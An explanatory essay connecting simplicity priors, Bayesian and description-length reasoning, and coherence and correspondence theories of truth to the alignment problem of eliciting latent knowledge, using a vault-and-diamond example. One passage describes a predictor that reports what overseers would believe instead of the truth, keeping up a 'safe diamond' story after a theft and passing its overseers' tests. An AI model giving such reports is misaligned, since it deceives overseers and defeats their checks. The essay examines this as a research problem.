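# Does a simplicity prior favour true world models or merely coherent ones?

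## What is a simplicity prior, and what makes a world model true rather than coherent?

A simplicity prior is a rule for learning from data that gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions a higher initial probability. It formalises Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Statisticians use such rules to choose between models, and many researchers think that neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, favour simple solutions in a similar way. A learner that follows the rule ends up with a compact account of its observations, but that account may not describe the world that produced them. Philosophers have long debated a version of this problem in terms of coherence and truth. It has become a practical problem in AI safety because people want AI systems to tell them what is going on.

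### Two models of one video

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagine a building called the SmartVault that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many moving parts, which an AI system operates because no human knows how to. The system includes a predictor that takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would judge good, which normally means that the diamond is still on its pedestal. But many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

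In one variant of the story, a robber puts up a fake screen. Two models then fit the same footage. In the diamond model, the diamond is on its pedestal and the camera is filming it. In the screen model, the diamond is gone and the camera is filming a screen that shows a diamond on a pedestal.

The footage is the observation. The hidden state, which produces the footage without appearing in it, is where the diamond is and whether anything stands in front of the lens. A world model is a representation, in a theory or inside a machine, of the things and processes that produce observations. Two world models are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations but differ on what produces them.

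Two models can fit all the data so far without being equivalent. In the ARC variant, the screen later rips, which gives a person watching the video a clue. If the screen model allows for rips, the two models' predictions differed all along, even though they agreed on the early frames. Equivalence also depends on the sensors, since a second camera behind the screen would distinguish the models. Christiano and colleagues consider adding cameras that watch each other, but they do not want to rely on this because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them. They also think it would be bad to have to install more and more sensors to protect the diamond from one's own AI.

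Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a way to write the situation down. An observation function $\alpha$ turns a state of the world $w$ into data. A network computes on the data, and $f_1$ is its computation up to the point where a researcher looks inside. The network contains a world model if a simple read-out $g$ of its internal state agrees with a simplifying map $\varphi$ applied to the world itself:

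$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In their example, the world is a living room, the network steers a robot vacuum cleaner, and $\varphi$ reduces the room to the robot's state on a floor plan. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must be simple, because otherwise one could choose any $g$ and define $\varphi$ to match it.

Let $\varphi$ be the answer to "is the diamond on the pedestal?" The state with the diamond and the state with the screen give the same footage, so the left-hand side of the equation is the same for both, while the right-hand side is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A network that receives only the footage must therefore be wrong in at least one state, however well it predicts.

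The same difficulty arises outside the vault example. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) start from non-identifiability, the known negative result that different sets of hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well. For example, suppose two independent hidden quantities $a$ and $b$, each following the standard bell curve, determine the picture. Define $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and we can rewrite any formula that computes the picture from $a$ and $b$ to use $u$ and $v$ instead, so no amount of footage will show which pair is real.

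AI researchers also use "world model" more loosely. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions, and requires only that it represent enough for useful prediction and control. By that standard, the diamond model and the screen model are equally good while their predictions agree. Li and colleagues instead examine the network's internals. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but they see little use in calling such a table a model of the game.

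### Counting bits

We can't choose between the two models from the footage alone, but a simplicity prior lets us weigh them by length. We write each hypothesis in some fixed code and give a hypothesis of $L$ bits the weight $2^{-L}$, so every extra bit halves the weight.

There is a reason for this particular formula, and Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls it the most important observation of his tutorial. Take a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can always tell where one ends. Then the weights $2^{-L}$ add up to at most one, as probabilities must. With the three codewords 0, 10 and 11, for instance, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The link also runs the other way: any assignment of probabilities $P$ yields a code with lengths of $-\log_2 P$ bits, give or take rounding. Once someone has fixed the code,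 a short description and a high probability amount to the same thing. (Fixing the code is a real choice, and a different code can reverse the order of two hypotheses.)

Bayes' rule then combines the prior weight with the data. The probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing data $D$ is

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

where $P(H)$ is the prior, $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability that $H$ gives to the data, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists what the rule needs in order to work. The hypotheses must exclude one another, their priors must sum to one, and the correct hypothesis must be among them.

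The same calculation can be written using only lengths. A two-part code describes data by stating a hypothesis and then whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained, for a total of $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$ bits. One of Grünwald's examples is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the time each fall took. Copying out the whole table takes much more space than giving the coefficients of a quadratic formula, the heights, and the small differences between the recorded times and the formula's predictions. A more elaborate formula would shrink the differences but take longer to state, so the total is shortest for a formula of intermediate complexity. Because $L(D \mid H)$ equals $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, the hypothesis with the shortest two-part code also has the highest probability under Bayes' rule with the prior $2^{-L(H)}$.

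Back to the vault, with invented numbers. Suppose the diamond model takes 100 bits to state. The screen model takes 130, since it has to describe a robber and a screen on top of everything else. Each leaves 50 bits of footage unexplained, such as grain and flicker. The totals are 150 and 180 bits, and the odds in favour of the diamond model are

$$\frac{2^{-150}}{2^{-180}} = 2^{30} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion to one.}$$

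The 50 bits cancel. The calculation doesn't depend on where the diamond actually is, so a learner arrives at the same odds whether the diamond is on its pedestal or gone. More footage of the same kind doesn't change the odds, because each new frame adds the same number of bits to both totals.

Now suppose the screen rips. The torn frames add 80 bits to the diamond model's total, because nothing in that model gives a reason to expect them, but only 20 bits to the screen model's. The totals become 230 and 200, and the odds reverse to a billion to one in favour of the screen model. So a learner with a lopsided prior can still change its mind if the models differ somewhere in what they predict, but if they never differ, the prior alone determines which one the learner favours.

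*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes a case much like the vault. Someone looking for a house assumes a street sign is correct, without first ruling out that somebody has switched it or that a hoax has altered every sign in town. The treatise argues that nobody could function without this disposition, which seems right for street signs. The same trust seems harder to justify for the vault, where a powerful search is looking for actions that make the video look good. A staged video may therefore be much less unusual than a switched street sign, and a learner would have to include the search in its model of the world to take that into account.

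Grünwald would not treat the billion to one as odds about which model is true. In his account, preferring short descriptions is a strategy for learning from limited data, and a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He says that using the method does not imply a belief that simpler models are more likely to be true. A Bayesian who uses $2^{-L}$ as a degree of belief does the same calculation but draws a stronger conclusion, about how likely each model is to be true.

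### Definition, evidence and selection

What would it be, then, for one of the two models to be true? Philosophers have given two classic answers that matter here.

The correspondence theory of truth is the view that a statement is true when it matches how the world is. In Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* treats as canonical, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none.

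The coherence theory of truth is the view that a statement is true when it belongs to a suitable coherent system of beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, its supporters hold that other statements make a statement true, while correspondence theorists hold that objective features of the world do.

Coherence here means consistency and mutual support, and both models of the footage have it. The screen model contains no contradiction, and its parts support each other, since the theft explains the screen and the screen explains the picture. On the correspondence theory, at most one of the two models is true, and which one depends on where the diamond is. The contrast between a true world model and a merely coherent one relies on that theory. A true model gets the hidden state right, while a merely coherent one has parts that fit each other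 and the observations but gets the hidden state wrong. Coherence theorists have arguments against drawing the line there. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence, compared with 6.9% for epistemic theories, the family that includes coherence.

Much of the confusion about simplicity and truth comes from conflating what truth is, what counts as evidence of it, and what a learning procedure selects.

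Russell and his opponents proposed theories of what truth is, which do not by themselves provide a way to check whether a given belief is true. Water is H₂O, but a person can find out whether a glass contains water by tasting it or asking somebody reliable, without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, someone can hold that truth is correspondence and still use coherence, or simplicity, as a sign of it. The philosopher Brand Blanshard denied this in 1939, arguing that if coherence is the test of truth, then truth must consist in coherence, because nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches an independent reality. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. A good but fallible test can give wrong results, and one should expect it to.

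When a learning procedure selects a hypothesis by minimising the total description length $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$, anyone can check the choice by adding up the lengths, without judging whether the hypothesis is true. Concluding that the selected model is probably true requires an extra premise, that in worlds like ours models with short descriptions tend to be true. That premise may be correct, but neither the calculation nor successful prediction establishes it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* states explicitly that a learner can predict well without identifying the true hypothesis.

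In the vault example, truth, evidence and selection are separate. The position of the diamond makes one model true. The footage is evidence of that position, as a second camera's footage or a walk into the room would be. The models' lengths, 150 and 180 bits, determine which one the learner selects.

### Why the answer matters for getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot check. In the vault, the diamond and the screen look the same to people watching the video, but the predictor may be able to distinguish them because it has also modelled the consequences of the actions. If those actions put a screen in front of the camera, the predictor could hardly have forecast the picture correctly without representing the screen internally. Christiano and colleagues want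 to be able to ask it whether the diamond is still there. But people can train it to answer only on cases they understand themselves, where the honest answer is the same as the one a person would give after watching the video. Such training data fit both ways of answering equally well, much as the footage fitted two models, so the learner's inductive biases determine which one it learns. Christiano and colleagues suspect that checking answers for consistency would not be enough, and they describe inductive biases, such as a preference for simple models that have worked before, as "extremely important for distinguishing between multiple consistent stories". If simplicity favours honest answers, ordinary training could do much to produce them. If it favours saying what people would believe, a system could keep reporting a safe diamond after a theft and pass every test its overseers know how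 to set. Which of the two is simpler may well vary from one predictor to another.

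## Is a coherent set of beliefs true, or at least likely to be true?

Coherence theorists hold that truth is just coherence. If they are right, a model that is coherent enough is true simply because it is coherent, so no such model is merely coherent. A more modest view is that truth is correspondence with reality and coherence is evidence of it, as agreement between two witnesses is evidence for their story.

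### Truth as membership in a system

Textbooks usually call F. H. Bradley, Harold Joachim and Brand Blanshard coherence theorists. Bradley and Joachim were British idealists who wrote around 1900, and Blanshard was their American follower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for idealists, reality is something like a collection of beliefs. On this view, a belief can't be true by matching something that isn't a belief, so its truth must consist in how it fits with other beliefs. Since beliefs fit together more or less well, truth comes in degrees.

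Bradley thought that reality is one connected whole and that every ordinary judgment separates a part of it from the rest. Judging that the diamond is on the pedestal distorts both by separating them from everything around them. On his view, the further a judgment is from the whole, the less true it is. Even a single judgment about all of reality would fall short, because describing reality means dividing it into things and relations. Joachim, in an extract in the anthology *Reading for Philosophical Inquiry*, identified truth with "systematic coherence", the property that makes something a "significant whole". In such a whole every part involves every other part, and even 2 + 2 = 4 is true only as part of the system. Blanshard likewise wanted a system in which each judgment would entail all the rest.

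This is much stronger than consistency, and it has to be, because two claims that can't both be true can each be consistent with the same evidence. For example, all the footage from the vault is consistent with somebody having cut the diamond in Antwerp, and also with somebody having cut it in Mumbai.

Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?*, argue that none of these three philosophers held what is now called the coherence theory. On their reading, Bradley thought that a true judgment must be identical with reality, and that reality happens to be coherent. The label seems to have come from Bertrand Russell, who used it in 1907 while attacking Joachim's book. Bradley had written of "system" and adopted the word "coherence" a year later. If this history is right, the idealists offer little help to someone who wants to call a compact model of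 camera footage true because its parts fit. That person would also need the idealists' metaphysics, which few philosophers now accept.

Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel adopted a coherence theory of truth in the 1930s for different reasons. They were logical positivists, who took science as their model of knowledge. They wanted to know what a scientist can check a statement against, and had no interest in showing that reality is mental. The systems of pure mathematics and theoretical physics strongly influenced them, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Coherence Theory of Truth*.

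Neurath argued in *Protocol Sentences* (1932) that science has no conclusively established records of observation to start from. The positivists called such a record a protocol sentence, meaning a statement that a named person observed something at a certain time and place. The observer may have been confused or dishonest, and the printer may have made a mistake. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. When a new sentence contradicts the system of sentences they already accept, they can reject it, or keep it and change the system. Either way, they compare sentences with other sentences and never compare a sentence with a bare fact.

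This is a good description of how people revise their beliefs, but it doesn't establish a theory of truth. Even if we can never know that a statement corresponds to reality, only that it coheres with our other beliefs, it may still correspond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher James Young that tries to fill this gap. He holds that a statement's truth conditions are the conditions under which speakers make a practice of asserting it. Speakers can go only by conditions they can recognise, and if they never get outside their beliefs, they can recognise only coherence with those beliefs. So coherence is what makes the statement true. The argument is valid, but it relies on a view of meaning that a correspondence theorist will reject. When someone asks whether the diamond is still there, they normally take themselves to be asking about the diamond,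 even if they can answer only from their own beliefs.

### The hanged bishop

Russell objected in 1907 that a false statement can belong to a coherent system. His example was the claim that William Stubbs, an Anglican bishop, was hanged for murder. One can build a consistent system around this claim by adding a victim, a trial and a hangman, and the parts will support each other. If coherence with a system were enough for truth, the claim would be true.

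Russell argued that a defender who rejects the story because it clashes with known facts is using the ordinary notion of truth to decide which system to build. "Known facts" here means statements that are true in the ordinary sense. Appealing to experience doesn't help either, because anyone can picture the bishop on the gallows, and picturing it is also an experience. To exclude it, the defender has to count only experiences in which people learn something true.

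Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, made a similar argument against his fellow positivists. He agreed that a statement in pure geometry need only fit the axioms. But he thought that if statements about the world needed only to be consistent, a careful fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook. He imagined inventing a grotesque world and placing it on a distant star, where no observation could contradict it. He added that even this precaution is unnecessary, because if only agreement among statements matters, he can ask everyone else to adapt their statements to his. And a set of statements that contains contradictions can usually be made consistent in several ways, depending on which statements we drop, so requiring only consistency allows many systems that contradict each other.

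Schlick considered a repair that comes close to a simplicity prior. When statements conflict, we would keep the ones that let us restore consistency with the fewest changes to the whole system. He rejected this principle of economy because we must first decide which statements it applies to. If it covers everything anyone has ever asserted, it includes jokes and lies, and to exclude those we have to ask where each statement came from. Schlick thought that once we know this, we have almost no need for economy to choose among statements. That seems too strong, since several theories often fit the same data from good sources. But he was right that economy can't replace the question of origin, since even the shortest summary of a collection of fairy tales would describe the tales and not the real world.

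The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty for coherence theorists who appeal to simplicity or to the size of a system, which is that two incompatible systems could be equally simple or equally large. Description length would break most of these ties, but only after someone has chosen a code, and a coherence theorist needs a reason for that choice that does not already appeal to the facts.

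The usual reply to Russell is that a system of beliefs counts only if someone actually holds it. Nobody believes the set of statements in which the bishop hangs, so coherence with it is irrelevant. This answers the original objection, but coherence theorists disagree about whose beliefs matter. Young chooses the largest consistent set of propositions that people now believe. In 1981, Hilary Putnam chose what people like us would believe at the limit of inquiry. Some idealists seem to have meant the beliefs of an omniscient being.

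These versions give different answers about the vault. Suppose its machinery has swapped the diamond for a fake and no person suspects anything. "The diamond is on its pedestal" fits what everybody now believes, so it is true on Young's version. On the limit-of-inquiry version, its truth depends on whether investigation would ever uncover the swap. On the omniscient-being version it is false, because such a being would know about the swap. But that version then gives the same answers as the correspondence theory, and it no longer supports the idea that a model could be true just because it fits our other beliefs.

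Ralph Walker objected in 1989 that the reply to Russell reintroduces facts. The coherence theorist singles out a set of beliefs, S, because people believe it, but must then explain what makes it true that people believe S. If the answer is coherence, the hanged-bishop system can include the statement that people believe the hanged-bishop system, and nothing has ruled it out. If the answer is that people simply do believe S, a fact has made a statement true. Young replied that coherence theorists can accept that there are facts about what people believe while holding that the truth of any statement about those facts consists in coherence. He is probably right that this is consistent, but a fact about the world still determines which system is chosen, whether or not any statement about that fact coheres with anything.

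There are also truths that cohere with nobody's beliefs. Jane Austen either wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she didn't, but nobody's beliefs settle which, and presumably nobody's ever will. A correspondence theorist says that there is a fact that nobody knows. A coherence theorist who relies on human beliefs has to say that the statement "she wrote exactly ten" is neither true nor false, and will add that the objection begs the question by assuming that a statement can be true even if nobody's beliefs settle it. The objection does assume that, but so does almost everyone who asks a question they cannot answer. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) also depends on this assumption.

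None of this refutes the coherence theory outright, but Candlish and Damnjanovic suggest a test that seems to count against it. It makes little sense to grant that a statement corresponds to reality and then ask whether it is true, but the question still seems open if we grant only that the statement belongs to the preferred set of judgments. From here on, "true" means what correspondence theorists mean by it.

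### Keeping a system in touch with the world

Most philosophers who now defend coherence defend it as a source of justification. They are trying to solve a regress problem. Suppose Lucy believes she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well. She believes that for further reasons, which need reasons of their own. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that the regress arises from mistakenly treating individual beliefs as the primary things to be justified. In his view, justification applies primarily to whole systems of beliefs, and a system is justified if it is coherent enough. He meant more by coherence than consistency. A system is more coherent when its beliefs support one another through many strong inferences, and less coherent when it splits into unconnected parts or leaves anomalies unexplained.

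The view that a coherent set of beliefs is likely to be true faces two obvious objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* treats as versions of the same problem. First, if coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to each other, it's hard to see why it should be evidence about the world outside them. Second, for each coherent system of beliefs, there seem to be equally coherent systems that contradict it.

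BonJour answered by requiring continuing input from observation. People find themselves with many beliefs that they didn't infer from anything, such as that a dog is barking, and he called these cognitively spontaneous. According to Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002), BonJour requires the system to include laws on which several kinds of spontaneous belief are usually right. Unlike a novelist, who controls every sentence of a novel, someone who meets this requirement can't choose what they will see and hear next, and any new observation may upset the system. On Charles Cross's reading, BonJour's degree of justification combines how coherent and how stable the beliefs have been, and for how long.

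The requirement excludes Schlick's distant star, at least for anyone who keeps looking at the sky, but it doesn't exclude rival systems that predict the same observations. In the vault, the diamond model includes a law that the camera reliably shows the pedestal, and the screen model includes a law that the camera reliably shows the screen. Both models meet the requirement, and both stay coherent until the screen rips. Olsson suspects that all the justification in BonJour's theory comes from the observation requirement and none from coherence. BonJour later gave up the theory for foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs, as *Coherence as a Test for Truth* notes.

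### When agreement is evidence

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described a more modest role for coherence. In his example, several witnesses, none of them very reliable, independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but together they can make the story highly probable, because false witnesses could tell so many different stories that they would be unlikely to agree by chance.

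Bayes' rule shows how this works. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, imagines a crime with ten suspects, each with a probability of 0.1 of being the criminal. One of them is Smith. Suppose that a witness will say Smith did it with probability 0.7 if he did, and with probability 0.2 if he did not. Write $A$ for Smith's guilt and $E_1$ for the first accusation. Then

$$P(A \mid E_1) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.07}{0.25} = 0.28.$$

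A second, independent witness with the same rates also accuses Smith:

$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7^2}{0.1 \times 0.7^2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.049}{0.085} \approx 0.58.$$

A third accusation would raise the probability of Smith's guilt to about 0.83, although no single witness could have made his guilt more likely than not. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 9, and each accusation multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5.

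"Independent" has a precise meaning here. Given the truth about Smith, the first accusation makes the second neither more nor less likely:

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A), \qquad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A).$$

Until we know whether Smith is guilty, the accusations are still related. The first makes his guilt more likely, which raises the probability of a second accusation from 0.25 to 0.34. For the accusations to be independent, they must be connected only through Smith's guilt or innocence.

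Now suppose the second witness repeats whatever the first one says. Once the first has accused Smith, the second is certain to accuse him too, whether or not he is guilty. Her report therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 0.28, as it would after a hundred such reports. If she copies half the time and otherwise reports independently, her report still counts as evidence, but it raises the probability only to about 0.36.

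Suppose instead that the witnesses have no information and each picks one of the ten suspects at random. Two of them will both name Smith only one time in a hundred, but this is equally likely whether he is guilty or innocent, so their agreement leaves the probability of his guilt at 0.1.

BonJour and Lewis disagreed about this last case. Lewis insisted that each report needs some credibility of its own, however slight. BonJour replied that independence is enough, since a high degree of agreement among independent witnesses would eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. Michael Huemer proved in 1997, and Olsson later proved more generally, that Lewis was right if independence has the meaning above. A report that gives $A$ no support on its own must be equally likely whether $A$ is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and any number of such reports leaves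 the odds unchanged. Coherence can therefore amplify credibility only when individual reports already have some.

Defenders of BonJour have tried changing the conditions. Roche argues that BonJour meant only that each report leaves its content as likely to be false as true, a probability of 0.5. But if a single accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, it is already substantial evidence, and a second independent one would raise the probability to 0.9. Huemer, who later changed his mind about his own proof, proposed that a report lacks credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged when the other witness fails to confirm it. On that definition, and with a looser notion of independence, agreement can raise the probability of $A$. But a single report then raises it too before the second witness is heard, because its effect is an average over the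 case where she agrees, which raises the probability, and the case where she doesn't, which leaves it unchanged. So this version still seems to need the individual credibility that Lewis had asked for.

Some philosophers abandon the probabilistic framework instead. Ted Poston argues that Lewis's conclusion is an artefact of probability theory and does not carry over to explanatory coherence. He may be right, but anyone who takes this view must explain in some other way how agreement among useless sources could be evidence for anything.

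### More coherent and less probable

In Lewis's example the witnesses all say the same thing, but a system of beliefs usually contains many different claims that fit together better or worse. A measure of coherence is truth-conducive if a set of claims that is more coherent by that measure is more likely to be true as a whole, other things being equal.

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent does not make it more likely to be true. In their detective story, several credible witnesses saw Mr Dunnit commit a murder, while another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective's beliefs don't fit together well until he discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin, which would explain the conflicting reports. The larger set of beliefs is more coherent than the original, but it must be less probable, because it contains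 all the original beliefs plus new ones that could also be false.

The argument is wrong to compare how probable the claims were before anyone reported them, because the detective has the reports. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that, given all the reports, a larger and more coherent set can be more probable than the smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument with a simpler case about an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, Carl reports that Tweety can't fly, and then Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin.

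Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tweety comes from a zoo where 1% of the animals are penguins, 0.1% are other flightless birds, 48.9% are birds that fly, and 50% are flightless animals that aren't birds. Before any reports, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 1.1%, and the chance that Tweety is a penguin is lower, at 1%, as Klein and Warfield would say. As before, each witness makes a given claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After Jane's and Carl's reports, the chance that both are right is about 3.7%. After Rick's, the chance that all three are right is about 11%. The probability rises because Rick's report is also evidence, which here outweighs the lower prior probability of the larger set of claims.

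A longer world model therefore isn't less credible than a shorter one merely because it says more, since there may be evidence for the extra claims. But if someone adds a twin or a screen without evidence, only to make the story fit better, the longer story is less likely to be true than the shorter one, as Klein and Warfield argue.

### The impossibility results

Two results showed that there is no general link between coherence and truth, even under assumptions that seemed reasonable. These were that the witnesses are independent, that each is somewhat reliable, and that their reliability is held fixed when comparing one set of claims with another.

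Both need a way to put a number on coherence. One measure, which Olsson and David Glass proposed independently, is overlap, the probability that all the claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is:

$$C_1(A, B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A \vee B)}.$$

Tomoji Shogenji's measure compares the probability that all the claims are true with what it would be if they had nothing to do with each other:

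$$C_2(A, B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}.$$

If two witnesses both name Smith, the overlap is 1 and Shogenji's measure is 10. If both say only that it was Smith, Jones or Brown, the overlap is still 1 but Shogenji's measure falls to about 3.3, since agreement on a vaguer claim is less striking. Philosophers have proposed many other measures and have not agreed on one. The impossibility results hold whichever measure is used, but they assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who reports them.

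In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that a measure of coherence can't always identify the more probable of two sets of claims. They found two sets of three claims for which the more probable set depends on how reliable the witnesses are. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it ranks the two sets the same way at every level of reliability, and at some level that ranking is wrong.

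An invented example shows how the order can flip. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly $i$ of the three claims are false, and let $x$ be the rate at which a witness asserts a false claim divided by the rate for a true one. Each false claim then costs a factor of $x$, and the probability that all three are true, given that three witnesses assert them, is

$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + a_3 x^3}.$$

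In the first set, all three claims are true with probability 0.1, and exactly two are false with probability 0.9. In the second set, all three are true with probability 0.1, exactly one is false with probability 0.3, and all three are false with probability 0.6. Suppose witnesses assert a true claim with probability 0.8.

| Chance of asserting a false claim | First set all true | Second set all true |
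|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.173 |

The first set is more probable when the witnesses are fairly good, and the second is more probable when they are poor. Good witnesses rarely assert two falsehoods between them, so the main way the first set could be wrong becomes very unlikely. Poor witnesses assert falsehoods so often that the spread of errors over the alternatives matters more. Overlap ranks the second set higher, at 0.25 against 0.1, which is wrong for the good witnesses, but a measure that ranked the first set higher would be wrong for the poor ones.

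Olsson's 2005 theorem requires only two witnesses who say the same thing, and it applies to any coherence measure whose value for such a pair depends on the claim's prior probability. The witnesses may or may not be reliable, and we update our opinion of their reliability from their reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a reliable witness always tells the truth about the claim, and that an unreliable one asserts it at random, with a probability equal to its prior probability. Two witnesses both name Smith, while another two both say "Smith, Jones or Brown". If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, the agreement on Smith is more likely to be right, at 0.93 against 0.89. If each has only a 5% chance, it is less likely to be right, at 0.21 against 0.37. Shogenji's measure rates the agreement on Smith as more coherent in both cases.

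The vaguer claim was three times as probable as the other before anyone spoke, and Olsson's theorem lets this prior probability vary. But Bovens and Hartmann hold it fixed, at 0.1 for both sets in the table, and the order still flips. Objecting to unequal priors therefore doesn't rescue coherence in general.

### Replies

Some critics argue that the theorems hold too little fixed. This is perhaps the most promising objection to their assumptions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that anyone who keeps adding conditions will eventually make coherence truth-conducive by definition. Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence and has also questioned whether coherence depends only on the content of the claims. That second assumption is hard to give up, because whether two stories fit together doesn't seem to depend on who tells them.

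Others accept the theorems and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. Roche (2013), in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence implies an increase in the probability of truth, though the increase may be small. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, more coherent sets are usually more probable. The theorems allow this because they show that there are exceptions, not how common they are.

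Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, tested how well coherence separates true sets of claims from false ones. They simulated between 5 and 100 possible worlds with random probabilities and picked one as the actual world. They also generated sets of two to seven claims, counting a set as true only if every claim in it held in the actual world. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, all the overlap measures of coherence they tested scored above 0.5 but well below 1. A new measure, which divides the overlap by what it would be if the claims were independent, was among the best.

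Hartmann and Trpin's result depends on every claim in their simulations coming with a true piece of evidence that makes it more probable. They explicitly add this condition because fairy tales are highly coherent but have no connection to reality. The simulations therefore show that coherence is a useful guide among claims that already have some connection to the facts, which is close to what Lewis said about witnesses.

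Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, helps to explain why coherence itself seems to be evidence of truth. In his simple model, a hypothesis's prior probability and its relation to each piece of evidence determine its final probability. The calculation about Smith likewise uses the prior, the witnesses' rates and their independence, with no separate term for coherence. When independent and fairly reliable witnesses agree, their individual reports raise the probability, but we notice the agreement.

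Agreement between sources is evidence for a claim when the sources are independent and each is somewhat reliable. This is a narrower result than BonJour hoped for, but still useful. Disagreement is useful too, because if two claims contradict each other, at least one is false.

The parts of a single world model rarely meet the condition for their agreement to count as evidence. A learner adjusts them all to fit the same footage, and often to fit each other, so their agreement may be better evidence about the learner than about the vault. Any method that searches a model for coherent answers has the same problem. A second camera can be an independent witness, but only if whatever might make the first camera's footage misleading would not also affect the second's. If both cameras face the same screen, the second is like the witness who copied, and the probability stays at 0.28.

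## Does preferring the simplest theory lead to the true one?

If a world model's coherence is poor evidence that the model is true, simplicity may be a better guide. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and this often seems to work well. It is much harder to explain why this preference should help them find the truth.

### The circularity puzzle

Among theories that fit the data equally well, Occam's razor picks the simplest whether the truth is simple or complex. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), compares the razor to a broken thermometer with no mercury in it, which can't indicate the temperature because nothing in it changes when the temperature does. A fixed bias towards simplicity would help if we already knew that the truth was simple, but we usually don't.

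Some philosophers recommend simple theories because simple theories are easier to test and explain more. Kelly calls this wishful thinking, because if the truth were complex, it would not have those advantages.

A Bayesian argument also favours the simpler model, and it doesn't seem to assume that the truth is simple. Suppose a screen in the vault could show any of ten pictures, and only one matches the footage. We give the diamond model and the screen model a probability of 1/2 each, and divide the screen model's half equally among the ten pictures. The footage rules out nine of them, which leaves odds of 1/2 to 1/20, or ten to one in favour of the diamond. The simpler model ends up more probable even though we gave both models the same probability at the start.

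Kelly objects that we could just as well have given equal probabilities to all eleven possibilities, which would make the odds even once we had seen the footage. We can't treat both the theories and the detailed possibilities equally, so either choice favours some over others. In the vault, the right choice depends on how the picture got onto the screen. A competent thief would choose the picture that matches, so odds of ten to one in favour of the diamond would be far too high.

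### Reaching the truth eventually

Formal learning theory is the study of which methods of inquiry are guaranteed to reach the right answer, and how efficiently they do so. It grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* introduces it with the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She answers "yes" after the first black raven and changes her answer only if she sees a raven of another colour. If every raven she will ever see is black, she is right from the start, and otherwise she is right once she sees the first exception. Her method converges to the truth, which means that in every possible case it eventually reaches the correct answer and keeps it.

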